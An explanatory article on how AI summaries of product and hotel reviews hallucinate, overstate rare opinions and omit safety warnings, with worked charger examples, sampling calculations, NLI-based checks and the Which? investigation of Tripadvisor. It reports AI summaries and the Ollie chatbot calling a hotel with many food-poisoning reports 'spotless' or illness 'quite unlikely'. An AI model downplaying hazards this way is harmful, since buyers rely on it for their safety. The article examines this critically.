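# How AI summaries of customer reviews mislead buyers, and how to check them for hallucination and missing safety warnings

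## Review summaries and the ways they can mislead

Opinion summarization means producing a short text that reports what many reviewers said about a product or service. Shops, travel sites and app stores now use AI for this and print the result above the individual reviews, where buyers see it first. The Digital Trends article *Amazon expands use of generative AI to summarize product reviews* reproduced an early example for an air purifier, from Amazon's tests in June 2023. According to the summary, many customers praised how the machine cleared the air, and some had "mixed opinions on its effectiveness in reducing allergies and asthma". It gave no quantities other than "many" and "some". A last line told readers that AI had written the text from customer reviews.

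Amazon opened AI review summaries to some of its US mobile shoppers on August 14, 2023 (Hadero and Ivanova, *Amazon’s new fake reviews solution*, 2023). It promised a paragraph on the features and sentiment "frequently mentioned across written reviews", and said 125 million customers had left nearly 1.5 billion reviews and ratings in the previous year. Tripadvisor announced its hotel summaries on October 25, 2023 (Hospitality Today, *Tripadvisor launches AI-powered hotel review summaries*, 2023). Apple brought summaries to the App Store in March 2025 with iOS 18.4 (AppleInsider, *Apple explains how App Store reviews are summarized with AI*). Apple limits them to 100 to 300 characters and wants them to reflect "broad user opinion". Reddit, the newest large entrant, launched Reddit Reviews in November 2026, covering around 10,000 products in the United States (Oberoi, *Reddit Reviews want to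 turn user discussions into easily digestible product reviews*, 2026).

In *Local Consumer Review Survey 2026*, conducted for the marketing-software firm BrightLocal, Murphy (2026) asked 1,002 US adults how they would use an AI summary when choosing a local business. Of these, 18% said they would not read it, 23% would decide on the summary alone, 14% would look at the summary and the overall star rating, and 45% would go on to read or search the reviews. The two middle groups, 37% in total, would choose without opening a single review. People may misjudge their own habits, and they may choose products differently from local businesses, but the figures suggest that many buyers will never see the reviews that could correct a bad summary.

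### From copied sentences to language models

*Beyond Opinion Mining* (Amplayo, Bražinskas and colleagues, 2022) divides review summarization into choosing the opinions that matter and wording the summary. An extractive summary copies sentences from the reviews, while an abstractive one is newly worded. LexRank and TextRank, two extractive systems from 2004, rank sentences by how much they have in common with the other sentences and copy the highest-ranked ones. A sentence that resembles no other ranks low, whatever it is about.

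Neural networks made fluent rewording possible, but they are trained on examples, and hardly anyone had written summaries of large sets of reviews. Some researchers got around this shortage with autoencoders, networks that compress a text into a list of numbers and then rebuild the text from it. A summarizer of this type compresses every review, combines the lists, often by averaging them, and turns the result back into words. Other researchers treated one real review as if it were the summary of several others and trained a network to predict it from them. Much of this work aimed for consensus. Bilal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Template-based Abstractive Microblog Opinion Summarisation*, observed that summaries of product reviews generally contain only the consensus opinion. For their own collection of tweets, they had journalists write up the majority and minority opinions separately.

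Large language models came next. These are networks trained on vast amounts of text that can follow written instructions. In *Prompted Opinion Summarization with GPT-3.5*, Bhaskar, Fabbri and Durrett (2022) used a model from OpenAI to summarize reviews and compared it with older systems. In their example, the systems summarized reviews of one hotel's rooms. The extractive system included a sentence about the price of parking. AceSum, a small neural model, produced the claim that "the bathroom had a king size bed and a sofa". The GPT-3.5 summary was fluent and sensible. It described spacious, clean rooms in a hotel that seemed to be aging, with a noisy air conditioner and a slow shower drain.

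The three researchers also rated summaries for 50 hotel-topic pairs. The extractive system scored 3.00 out of 3 for factual accuracy, as expected since it copies sentences, but only 2.30 out of 5 for relevance. The most relevant GPT-3.5 system scored 2.85 for accuracy and 4.60 for relevance. These are the developers' own ratings of a small sample, but they fit the researchers' observation that GPT-3.5 seldom made blatantly wrong statements, and that its errors were in weighing opposed views and generalizing from specific remarks.

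Length caused some of the trouble. A hotel in their data had 100 reviews, about 16,000 words, which was too much for the model to read at once. The researchers had it summarize portions and then summarize the summaries, and found that repeated rounds made the result vaguer and less faithful to the reviewers' main views. Newer models accept far more text, but some methods still give them only a selection of the reviews. In *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization*, Marozzo and Iannicelli (2026) pick a small, balanced sample before calling the model, partly to save money and partly because models given uncontrolled input "tend to overweight majority viewpoints".

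### Four faults in one set of reviews

Eight invented reviews of a phone charger are enough to show what can go wrong.

| Reviewer | Stars | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Takes my phone from empty to full in no time. |
| 2 | 5 | Very fast, and it fits in a coat pocket. |
| 3 | 5 | Charges my phone and my tablet quickly. Good price. |
| 4 | 4 | Quick charging, but the cable is short. |
| 5 | 5 | My old charger ran so hot that I worried about a fire. This one stays cool. |
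| 6 | 2 | The cable stopped working after two months. |
| 7 | 2 | The plug is loose in the socket and the cable is too short to reach my bed. |
| 8 | 1 | It caught fire on the bedside table while we were asleep. |

Suppose the summary includes the sentence "Customers appreciate the two-year warranty," but nobody in the table mentions a warranty. That sentence is a hallucination, meaning a statement that the reviews do not support. It is a hallucination even if the charger does have a two-year warranty, because the sentence is about what customers wrote. Bhaskar and colleagues give the example of a summary that describes a burst pipe flooding a hotel room when no guest reported this.

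A rare view presented as common is harder to spot, because it has a real source. "Several customers had the cable stop working" comes from Reviewer 6, and only the word "several" is false. Bhaskar and colleagues found this error in a GPT-3.5 summary of hotel reviews. One guest had remarked that you needed to drive everywhere. The summary attributed this remark to "a few reviewers", along with a complaint that the hotel was not centrally located, which contradicted what other guests had written.

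*Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization* (Malon, 2023) proposes opinion prevalence, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how common a summary's opinions are among the reviews. The score is the average share of reviews that support each statement in the summary. For example, if four of eight reviews support "It charges quickly" and one supports "The cable stops working", the statements score 0.5 and 0.125. A summary consisting of those two sentences scores their average, about 0.31.

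A summary can also shift the balance of praise and complaint. "It charges quickly, fits in a coat pocket and works with a tablet" is true, but a buyer who read only that would not guess that three of the eight customers were unhappy. Polarity, a number for how positive or negative a text is, can measure the shift. If each review with four or five stars counts as +1 and each with one or two as −1, the eight reviews average +0.25. The summary contains only praise, so it scores +1. Sometimes the shift is deliberate. *Google AI writes positive-only review summaries into Search ads in 4 markets* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google adds summaries of only the positive reviews to search advertisements in four markets. Advertisers cannot edit the text, and Google shows it only when it predicts that the advertisement will do better with it.

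Now take a summary written with more care:

> Four of the eight customers praise the fast charging. One likes the small size and another likes the price. Two find the cable short, and another says it failed after two months.

Every sentence in the summary is true and every count is exact. Two sentences are favorable and one is unfavorable, so its polarity is +0.33, close to the reviews' +0.25. But the summary doesn't mention the fire. Leaving out information in the reviews that a buyer would need is called an omission. The summary is about 170 characters long, so a sentence about the fire would easily fit within Apple's limit of 300.

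A fire is a tail risk, a rare event with severe consequences, so any rule that favors common opinions makes a summary less likely to mention it. For example, a summary that says a charger is fast (four reviewers) and its cable is short (two) has an opinion prevalence of 0.375. Adding "It caught fire", which one reviewer reported, lowers the score to 0.29. Tripadvisor has conceded that serious but relatively rare issues "may not be identified as a dominant theme", as Pasola reported in *The hidden dangers behind Tripadvisor’s AI hotel summaries* (2026) for the British consumer group Which?.

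A hallucination check cannot find an omission, however accurate it is, because it only looks in the reviews for support for each sentence of the summary. It will find support for all three sentences of the careful summary above. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) makes the general point that an invented claim appears in the summary, where someone can verify it, but an omitted fact leaves nothing there to inspect. A search for omissions therefore has to start from the reviews.

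### Natural language inference

Much of the checking, in either direction, relies on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or leaves it open. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) defines the verdict as entailment if a true premise means the hypothesis must be true, contradiction if it means the hypothesis must be false, and neutral if the hypothesis could be either.

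Reviewer 8 wrote, "It caught fire on the bedside table while we were asleep." As a premise, that sentence entails the hypothesis "The product caught fire." Reviewer 2 describes a fast, pocket-sized charger, which may or may not have caught fire, so that review is neutral toward the same hypothesis. Reviewer 5 also uses the word "fire", but about an old charger, and says the new one stays cool, which a careful reader would call a contradiction of the hypothesis.

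Software learned from large sets of labeled examples to judge whether one sentence supports another. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) released 570,000 sentence pairs that people had written in a task based on image captions, about a hundred times more than any earlier collection of the kind. Reviews are more loosely worded than captions, and it can be hard to decide whether they support a statement. Malon told the people who labeled his review data that "We liked the clean rooms" does not support "The hotel room was clean and bright", because a clean room can be very dark.

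The verdict can help detect hallucinations or omissions, depending on which text is the premise and which is the hypothesis. To look for hallucinations, we use a review as the premise and a sentence of the summary as the hypothesis. To look for an omission, we can use the summary as the premise and a fact from the reviews as the hypothesis. For example, if a reviewer reports a fire but the summary does not entail "The product caught fire", the summary has omitted the fire.

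This second use works less well than it sounds. Karkehabadi and colleagues tested it on 80 pairs of summaries of other kinds of text, where one summary in each pair included a chosen fact and the other left it out. They scored each method by how often it ranked a summary with the omission as more suspect than one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The NLI check scored 0.640. Their own method scored between 0.764 and 0.825, depending on the language model used. It changes a fact in the source and measures whether a language model then assigns the same summary a lower probability. In the charger reviews, one might change "caught fire" to "fell apart". If the probability drops, the summary probably mentioned the fire, and if it hardly changes, the summary probably left the fire out.

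The method also reacts to changes in wording that don't affect the meaning, and when the researchers corrected for this, the scores dropped to between 0.591 and 0.624. They note that choosing which facts to test is outside the method's scope, so someone has to think of a risk such as fire before the method can test for it.

### Malon's two proposals

Malon, a researcher at NEC Laboratories America, had considered this problem in a 2023 paper on measuring whether summaries contain common opinions. In the ethics statement, he wrote that consumers may want to search reviews for tail risks, "such as a product catching ...". He hoped such events were uncommon, but if so, a method that looks for prevalent opinions may overlook them. He proposed two remedies, in a sentence each.

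One is sentiment conditioning, which means selecting the negative reviews or sentences first and summarizing only those. With the charger, that leaves Reviewers 6, 7 and 8, so the fire appears in one review in three instead of one in eight. The gain depends on what else people complain about. If a best-selling charger has four hundred reviews about its short cable, a single report of a fire is still rare among the complaints.

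His other remedy uses an NLI classifier instead of counting. Someone writes a risk statement, a sentence that names one hazard, such as "The product caught fire", and the classifier compares each review with it. A single match is enough to flag the hazard, however many reviews the product has. However, someone has to name each hazard beforehand, and a statement about fire will not match a review about an electric shock.

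Such a search can miss real reports or raise false alarms. Searching the eight reviews for the word "fire" flags Reviewers 5 and 8, but only Reviewer 8 reports the hazard. Precision, the share of flagged reviews that truly report the hazard, is therefore 50%. Recall, the share of true reports that the search flags, is 100%. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless reviews wrongly flagged, is one in seven. At that rate, a product with a thousand harmless reviews would produce around 140 false alarms. An NLI classifier should do better with reviews like Reviewer 5's, which use the word without reporting the event, but measuring how much better would take an experiment.

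Malon wrote that each remedy "might" reveal faults or risks, but he tested neither. In his experiments, he compared ways of judging whether a review supports a statement, then scored human and machine summaries by how common their opinions were. He did not test summaries made from negative reviews alone or search for fires or any other hazard.

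## Choosing reviews and themes: how reports of danger drop out

A report of a fire or an illness can disappear before a model writes the summary. The companies that have described their systems first discard some reviews, break others into short statements, sort the contents by theme and keep the biggest themes. These steps make a summary tidier or cheaper to produce, but a rare report can drop out at any of them.

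### Apple's pipeline, step by step

Apple described how it makes the App Store summaries in a post on its research blog. An invented one-star review of a food-delivery app can illustrate what might happen to a serious complaint during that process: "Three of us got food poisoning from a restaurant on here, and then the damn app crashed when I tried to report it."

Apple first removes reviews that contain spam, profanity or fraud. People who are hurt or frightened may well swear, and if "damn" counts as profanity, Apple's filter removes their reviews too. Apple does not report how many genuine complaints it loses this way.

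A language model then breaks each remaining review into what Apple calls insights, short statements in standardized wording that each cover one topic and express one sentiment. The invented review might yield "Food from a restaurant caused food poisoning" and "The app crashes when users report a problem." The later steps work from these statements, so if the model wrote "The food was bad" instead of mentioning food poisoning, those steps would have no information that anyone had fallen ill.

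Next, another model names the topic of each insight, and the system merges similar topics. It also sorts them into "App Experience" and "Out-of-App Experience" and gives priority to an app's features, performance and design. Apple gives food quality in reviews of a delivery app as an example of a low-priority topic. The crash could therefore rank above the food poisoning even if more people had complained about the food poisoning. This ranking helps readers judge how well the software works, but not whether it is safe to order food through it.

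The system then selects topics, giving priority to popular ones. Apple also considers balance, relevance, helpfulness and freshness, and makes sure that the chosen insights are consistent with the app's overall rating. Severity isn't a listed criterion, although helpfulness could perhaps cover it. The rating rule keeps a few harsh complaints from making a well-liked app sound terrible. But it also works against a report of food poisoning, which can seem inconsistent with an average of 4.7 stars.

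A model writes the summary from the selected insights. Apple trained it on summaries by human experts, and then on pairs of its own drafts and human-edited versions, mainly to teach it the intended style. The model can't mention the food poisoning unless a selected insight includes it.

During development, people rated thousands of sample summaries on four criteria. The safety criterion covered only harmful or offensive content in the summary, so a summary that left out reports of food poisoning could still pass. All the raters had to agree on safety, but a majority was enough for the other three criteria: faithfulness to the reviews, grammar and style, and whether the text would help someone decide on a download. A rater might mark a summary down for leaving out a danger, but only after finding the report among the reviews. Apple concluded that its summaries were faithful and helpful, but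 it published no scores.

### How often a sample misses every report

Apple's post doesn't mention sampling, but some shops give the model only part of what customers wrote. Boytsov, DeGenova and colleagues built a system for the furniture retailer Wayfair that uses at most 200 reviews per product (*End-to-End Aspect-Guided Review Summarization at Scale*, 2025).

Suppose 0.5% of a product's reviews, or one in 200, report a hazard. A review picked at random then has a 99.5% chance of not reporting it, so a random sample of *n* reviews has a 0.995ⁿ chance of missing every report. For a sample of 100, that chance is about 61%. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one report, the shop needs to sample at least 598 reviews, the smallest *n* for which 0.995ⁿ is 0.05 or less.

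| Share of reviews that report the hazard | Chance that a sample of 100 misses all of them | Chance that a sample of 200 misses all of them | Sample needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 13% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 37% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 82% | 2,995 |

The formula assumes that the shop samples only a small fraction of the product's reviews. If a product has 1,000 reviews and five of them report the hazard, a sample of 100 misses all five about 59% of the time, and a sample of 450 has a 95% chance of including at least one.

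Hepsiburada, a large Turkish online shop, samples reviews more carefully. Sahin, Eseoglu and colleagues explain in *Customer Review Summarization in Production with Large Language Models for e-Commerce Platforms* that its samples preserve the distribution of star ratings. This keeps a sample from being unusually positive or negative, but it hardly helps with rare hazards. Suppose a product has 10,000 reviews, 500 of them have one star, and 50 of those 500 report a fire. A sample of 100 in the same proportions would contain five one-star reviews and miss every fire report 59% of the time, almost as often as a plain random sample. Taking 20 reviews at each star rating would cut this to about 12%, but the sample would no longer reflect customers as a whole.

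Sahin and colleagues also favor reviews that seem informative, judging by signs such as length and helpful votes from shoppers. A detailed account of a fire would probably benefit, but "Caught fire, avoid" might not, because it is about as short as "great product", their example of a useless review. A new warning has also had little time to collect votes.

Limiting a summary to recent reviews can leave out reports of danger, much as sampling does. Tripadvisor told the consumer group Which? that it updates its summaries every month from the previous 12 months of reviews. If a hotel gets 200 reviews a year and one reviewer in 200 reports a hazard on average, about 37% of 12-month periods will contain no report of it. The limit keeps old complaints from counting against a hotel that has since fixed its kitchen, but it also removes evidence of dangers that recur every few years.

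New reports of danger can also take a while to affect a summary. Wayfair rewrites a summary once the number of new reviews reaches 10% of the existing number, so a sofa with 3,000 reviews needs 300 more before any of them can change the text. If the factory switches to a flammable fabric, the old summary stays up until those 300 reviews arrive.

A company willing to pay for it could often have a current model read every review. Sampling would then no longer leave out reports of danger, but the summary could still omit them in favor of more common themes.

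### Why common themes win

Boytsov and colleagues published a detailed account of how Wayfair chooses reviews and themes for its summaries. For each review, a language model lists up to five aspects of the product that the customer mentions, such as comfort or assembly, and labels the customer's opinion of each as positive, mixed or negative. The labels don't record severity, so "The cable is short" and "It caught fire" would both count as negative.

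The system then merges less common aspects into broader ones. Aspects with more than 30 mentions in the first batch of data kept their names, but the model could move rarer ones to a more general heading, such as "shipping speed" to "delivery". This reduced 178,054 aspects to 19,014 and made the vocabulary more consistent across products. However, a few reports of fires might end up under "safety" or, worse, under "quality". Quality was the most common aspect in the data Wayfair released, with 2.75 million mentions, 90% of them positive.

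For each product, the system keeps the five aspects that customers mention most. If a phone charger has 2,000 reviews, and 900 mention its speed, 500 the price, 300 the cable, 250 the size, 160 how long it lasted and 10 a fire, then fire ranks sixth and is left out. It would need more than 160 mentions to make the top five, and having the model read more reviews would not change the order. When a product has over 200 reviews, Wayfair also uses the top five aspects to choose which reviews the model will see. A review that mentions only the fire would not be chosen, though one that says "Charged quickly until it caught fire" might be, because it mentions speed.

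A rough calculation shows why the selection step matters so much. Suppose a sample of 200 reviews includes a report of a hazard 63% of the time, as in the table, the extraction step preserves its meaning 90% of the time, and the selection step keeps the theme 10% of the time. The last two figures are invented. If the steps are independent, which they may not be, the hazard reaches the writing stage about 6% of the time. Reading every review would raise that only to 9%, whereas always keeping hazard reports at the selection step would raise it to 57%.

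A summary can also omit a small theme by merging it into a larger one. *Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering* (2025) gives an example with three questions about train travel. Two are about booking a ticket, and the third is about cancelling one and getting a refund. The generated summary is "Questions about booking train tickets." Allowing the summary to list subtopics ("booking and cancelling train tickets") partly solves the problem, but the summary has to be long enough to fit them.

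Researchers call a related fault opinion smoothing. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes it as merging varied, detailed opinions into a single sentiment. The paper notes that large language models write more fluently than older systems but do not necessarily fix the problem.

A model given many opinions at once may not treat them equally. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of several public questions and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries represented those who said yes less well than everyone else. This is only indirect evidence about reviews, because the study was about political minorities and a person reporting a fire is not taking an unpopular position.

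Even if a report of danger reaches the writing stage, the summary's wording can make it sound trivial. Wayfair's staff checked 341 summaries against the reviews and found no errors in 285 of them. One summary they marked as wrong was for an outdoor product that some customers said had collapsed under light snow. The summary praised its sturdiness and mentioned "minor issues with leaks and misaligned parts". But the staff classed omissions as minor or major by how many aspects were missing, so leaving out a fire would count as minor, just as leaving out the color would.

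A company's instructions to the model can also make reports of danger more likely to drop out. Sahin and colleagues reproduce Hepsiburada's instructions, which tell the model to write a "concise, persuasive, and objective" summary, prioritize positive attributes, and add a "necessary amount" of constructive criticism. Another model then grades the summary, and Hepsiburada does not publish it if it still scores too low after up to three rewrites. The grading instructions prohibit "health suggestions" and call for a significant penalty if the text is "excessively negative". The stated reason for the penalty is that "the goal is to inform, not deter", but a report that a charger caught fire should deter buyers.

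The grader also has to check that the summary generalizes personal experiences to reflect what customers broadly think. This is hard to do honestly with a fire that happened to one customer, because the summary either presents it as a common complaint, which is false, or leaves it out.

One example in the paper compares four models' summaries of the same reviews of a gaming headset. Two of the summaries include the warning that long use can cause headaches. The summary from GPT-4.1, which Hepsiburada chose for its most important products, mentions "discomfort" instead. The one from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the best average score from human raters across the whole test, mentions only that the headset can feel heavy. This is a single example, and the paper doesn't show how many customers had headaches, but a reader of the Gemini summary wouldn't learn about them.

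### The Which? investigation

The fullest public account of missing warnings comes from the July/August 2026 issue of the Which? travel magazine. Which? compared Tripadvisor's AI summaries of several hotels with guests' reviews.

| Hotel | What guests reported | Tripadvisor's AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Riu Palace Santa Maria, Cape Verde | Food poisoning, raw chicken, flies and birds in the buffet food | "Spotless" cleanliness, restaurants that "earn rave reviews" |
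| Garza Blanca, Cancun | Several guests ill, including a wedding party | "Immaculate cleanliness", good feedback on the dining |
| Occidental Caribe, Dominican Republic | Half of a 68-person wedding party ill, a room that smelled of sewage, no running water, leaks from toilets on the floor above | "Abundant" amenities, "inconsistent" cleanliness, "maintenance issues" |
| Kaia Coracesium, Turkey | Repeated sexual harassment by male staff | "Friendly" service, with lapses "noted by a few" |
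| Britannia International, London | "Filthy" conditions and "horrendous" service, as quoted in Google's overview | Clean rooms, a "charming" atmosphere, "dated" decor, "inconsistent" service |

The Riu Palace had the most serious reports. In March 2026 Which? counted 102 mentions of food poisoning in the hotel's reviews but cautioned that this did not necessarily mean 102 sick guests. Between December 2025 and April 2026, guests posted 32 one- or two-star reviews, 14 of which described serious illness. Many people went to hospital, some flew home early, and one guest died in 2026. At least 412 holidaymakers have joined a group legal action over illness after staying at the hotel, with seven deaths reported since 2023. The hotel's owner, RIU, replied that its hotels in Cape Verde follow the strictest international hygiene standards and that outside consultants certify them.

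Illness was probably not a rare theme in this hotel's reviews. Which? did not give the total number of reviews, but the hotel would need about 20,000 for 102 to make up only 0.5% of them. Some of the 102 may have mentioned illness only to say that nobody fell ill, and some may have been too old for Tripadvisor's 12-month limit. Even so, the figures do not suggest a one-off incident, and the summary used the word "spotless" as well as leaving out illness.

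Which? also asked Ollie, Tripadvisor's trip-planning chatbot, about the risk of food poisoning at the Riu Palace. Ollie answered that this was "quite unlikely" and the hotel had a "strong reputation for high hygiene standards". Lack of space cannot explain that answer, because Which? had asked about the hazard directly. Tripadvisor said that Ollie selects reviews based on how detailed and recent they are, and matches them by language and context. It was also looking into examples where the reviews were for the wrong hotel. When Which? asked about the Britannia, Ollie at times seemed to confuse it with another hotel, then described it as generally clean.

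Google did better in the comparison. Its overview of the Riu Palace warned of "potential for illness", and when Which? added the island's name, Sal, to the search, the overview mentioned outbreaks of illness and birds in the buffet areas. For the Britannia, it added that guests often rated the chain among the worst in the UK, though some found it acceptable at very low prices. The remarks about outbreaks and the whole chain suggest that Google may have used sources beyond guests' reviews of each hotel. If so, the comparison shows that searchers could find a warning, but it doesn't show that Google summarizes reviews better.

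At Kaia Coracesium, two guests wrote that a member of staff had followed their daughters to ask for their social media details. One said a restaurant worker had followed her daughter upstairs to their room. Which? took the phrase about lapses in service as proof that Tripadvisor's AI had picked up these allegations and played them down. It may have, but the phrase could equally refer to slow waiters or a mistake at check-in. The quotes that Tripadvisor links to its summaries might have settled the question, but Which? did not report what they contained.

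The investigation also cannot show how often Tripadvisor's summaries leave out dangers. Which? chose the hotels it wrote about and did not say how many others it had looked at, so the bad summaries it found could be common or rare. To estimate the rate, someone would have to draw hotels at random, read their reviews for reports of harm and then check whether the summaries mention them.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a public monitor of harm from AI. Its entry *Tripadvisor AI Summaries Mislead Travelers, Downplay Serious Hotel Complaints* classes the case as an "AI Incident", meaning harm that has already happened, and lists physical injury among the types of harm. That goes further than the investigation by Which?. The investigation showed that guests fell ill and that the summary did not warn of it, but it named nobody who had booked because of the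 summary, and the legal action is against the hotel. AI wrote the entry, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as its official view.

### Tripadvisor's explanation and objection

Tripadvisor told Which? that its system treats reviews equally whatever their rating and highlights what reviewers mention most often. A "great location" or a "busy pool" therefore tends to be prominent, and a few reports of illness may not be. Tripadvisor did not say that the system had malfunctioned. It also did not clarify, when Which? asked, whether "I was hospitalised" carries the same weight as "I had a relaxing stay".

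Tripadvisor's *Revolutionizing Travel Reviews* (2024), an account by its machine-learning team, describes a system that uses a list of attributes fixed in advance, whereas Wayfair takes its aspects from the reviews themselves. Tripadvisor based the list, which includes cleanliness, value and location, on a survey that asked 6,000 people what they valued in reviews. One model searches the reviews for sentences about each attribute, and another scores their relevance and drops those below a strict threshold. GPT-4 then summarizes the remaining sentences for each attribute, and the overview at the top of the page is a summary of those summaries.

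A guest's sentence therefore has an effect only if it fits one of the attributes. "The buffet was filthy" clearly concerns cleanliness. "My son spent three days on a drip" might not score as relevant to any attribute, even though it is more informative about the danger.

Tripadvisor also gives each attribute a one-word verdict, such as "immaculate" for cleanliness, which it describes as "a concise representation of the majority view". If most guests at the Riu Palace found their rooms clean, "spotless" could accurately describe the majority view even if the buffet had made many people ill. Tripadvisor may have changed the system since 2024, but its statement to Which? about common themes fits the older description.

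Tripadvisor says it automatically suppresses a listing's AI summary when travelers warn of serious safety incidents "such as death, drugging or sexual assault". These categories resemble those of a filter it introduced in May 2019 to help people find reviews about safety. *TripAdvisor adds safety filter to show sexual assault reviews* (Adams, 2019) lists the filter's categories as sexual assault, death, drugging, trafficking, armed robbery and physical assault. Neither list mentions illness. "Such as" leaves room for other incidents, but the summary for the Riu Palace was still on display after dozens of mentions of food poisoning. Which? did not say whether any review on the page reported a death, so it is unclear whether the hotel should have triggered the rule as it stands. The summary for Kaia Coracesium was also still on display despite the reports of harassment.

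Tripadvisor's full reply, which Which? printed with its press release, rejected the premise of the investigation. The company argued that:

- the summaries are snapshots of large numbers of reviews and are not meant to replace them;
- readers can easily click through to the quotes behind each part of a summary, or to all the reviews, and need not trust the AI blindly;
- its safeguards, including the suppression rule, make sure that important safety information is properly visible, and it keeps monitoring and refining its models;
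- the new tools have not hidden or suppressed any review;
- the suggestion that they endanger travelers is "an unfounded claim" that seems designed to generate controversy;
- its users understand that AI is still developing and have the common sense to check its advice against more than a billion reviews and contributions.

Rory Boland, editor of Which? Travel, answered that Tripadvisor itself had chosen to put the summaries at the top of the page. He advised travelers to scroll past them and read the reviews, especially the one-star reviews, and to look at other sites.

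Tripadvisor is right that the reviews remain available, but this defense depends on people reading them. A careful reader of the Riu Palace page could have found the warnings, yet more than a third of the adults in Murphy's survey said they would choose a local business without opening a review. A summary that calls a hotel spotless also gives travelers less reason to check the reviews for hygiene problems.

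In a statement to the travel-news site PhocusWire in the summer of 2026, the company announced no changes and repeated that it "fundamentally disagrees" with Which? and that nothing is "hidden or removed". It described the summaries as a high-level snapshot of themes from positive and negative reviews, and again said that it suppresses summaries after reports of serious safety incidents.

PhocusWire also asked other travel companies how they keep their summaries balanced. Booking.com writes summaries for properties with at least 15 text reviews from the past three years, a longer period than Tripadvisor's. Its staff adjust the system if more users mark summaries as unhelpful. Google said it summarizes reviews on Maps only when it finds a consistent theme, good or bad. People and businesses can use a button to report a Google summary for an analyst to review, but a reader who has seen only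 the summary would not know that anything was missing.

GetYourGuide, which sells tours, always includes the most common constructive criticism in its review summaries alongside the praise. Buyers therefore see at least one drawback, but not necessarily the most dangerous one. If forty customers found a boat trip too long and two wrote that there were no life jackets, the summary would mention the length of the trip and could leave out the missing life jackets.

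## Checking each statement in a summary against the reviews

A summary of the right themes can still get them wrong, or include a claim that no customer made. To check for this, an auditor takes the summary apart and looks for support for each piece:

1. Split the summary into statements that each make one claim. "Customers like the fast charging and the two-year warranty" becomes "It charges quickly" and "It has a two-year warranty."
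2. Set aside words such as "many" and "a few", which the last step will test.
3. Give an NLI model one review as the premise and one statement as the hypothesis. The model returns the probability that the review entails the statement.
4. Count the review as support if the probability is above a chosen threshold, and repeat for every pair of review and statement.
5. Treat a statement with no supporting reviews as a probable hallucination. If the summary said "many customers", compare that with the count.

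Checking a four-statement summary against 200 reviews takes 800 comparisons. The result depends heavily on the entailment threshold, which varies between studies. *Faithful by Design* (2026) ran a similar check on 1,800 AI-written summaries of clinical trials and counted a sentence as faithful if its entailment probability exceeded 0.5. In Malon's experiments with product reviews, the best threshold was 0.04.

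### Malon's test of the automatic checks

Malon built a dataset called ReviewNLI to find out which automatic check agrees best with people. He started with 60 Amazon products, each with eight reviews and a human-written summary. He paired every summary sentence with every review of the same product, which gave 1,920 pairs. For each pair, three crowdworkers judged whether the review mostly or fully supported the sentence, and the majority decided the label. About a third of the pairs (627) were labeled as supported.

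The workers' instructions allowed some inference. For example, if a review said that children's tights had "already lasted several washings", workers were to accept it as support for a statement that the tights were durable and did not tear easily. But a review that called the candy pocket on a costume "huge" did not support a statement that the pocket was adorable.

Individual workers agreed with the majority 92.2% of the time, about the same as in two standard NLI datasets. This figure somewhat overstates agreement because each worker's own vote was one of the three that decided the majority. It implies that one worker dissented on about 23% of the pairs, so even careful readers often disagree about whether a review supports a statement.

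Malon then tested four kinds of automatic check, none of which had learned from reviews:

- ROUGE measures how many of the statement's words also occur in the review.
- SuperPAL extracts short propositions from both texts and estimates how well they match.
- QAFactEval writes questions that the statement answers, has a model answer them from the review, and compares the answers.
- SummaC uses an NLI model, either on the whole review or on each of its sentences, in which case it keeps the highest score.

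Malon compared the checks by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported pairs that a check accepts and the share of unsupported pairs that it rejects. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because a check that rejected everything would be right about 67% of the time, though its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing. He chose each threshold on 28 of the products and measured the accuracy on the other 32. He also reported the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen supported pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold.

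| Check | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC, whole reviews | 0.797 | 0.863 |
| SummaC, single sentences | 0.726 | 0.779 |
| SuperPAL, average match | 0.725 | 0.785 |
| SuperPAL, best match | 0.718 | 0.764 |
| ROUGE | 0.650 | 0.710 |
| QAFactEval | 0.596 | 0.607 |

For comparison, the workers' own error rates give them a balanced accuracy of about 0.91.

QAFactEval accepted only 21.5% of the supported pairs. Malon suspected that it was too fact-oriented to be useful for opinions. For example, it generated the question "What type of shoes run a bit narrow?" from a summary about shoes, which tests the type of shoe rather than whether the shoes are narrow.

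SummaC did better with whole reviews because reviewers spread information over several sentences. For example, a review of a charger might say, "I use it for my tablet. Full in an hour." It takes both sentences to imply that the charger charges a tablet quickly.

A threshold of 0.04 accepts a review even if the model assigns a 95% probability that it does not entail the statement. The threshold can be this low because NLI models learn a strict definition of entailment, under which the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. Tights that survive several washings could still tear easily, so a model might give that pair a probability of only 0.1, compared with perhaps 0.001 for an unrelated review. The low threshold separates loose support from no support, as the workers had done.

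### One threshold for counting, another for catching inventions

A threshold that suits counting can be a poor one for finding hallucinations. Suppose that SummaC accepts 80% of supported pairs and rejects 80% of unsupported ones (Malon reported only the average of the two rates). If a summary invents a warranty that none of the eight reviews of a charger mentioned, each review still has a 20% chance of counting as support. If the errors are independent, the chance that the check rejects all eight is 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so it would miss the invented warranty about 83% of the time. With 200 reviews, it would wrongly count about 40 as support.

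An auditor who knows the two rates can correct a count for these errors. If both are 80% and a quarter of the reviews support a statement, the measured share would be 35% (80% of the true supporters plus 20% of everyone else). The true share is therefore the measured share minus 0.2, divided by 0.6. This works reasonably well for common opinions, but not for a single report in a thousand reviews, because the false matches would far outnumber the real one.

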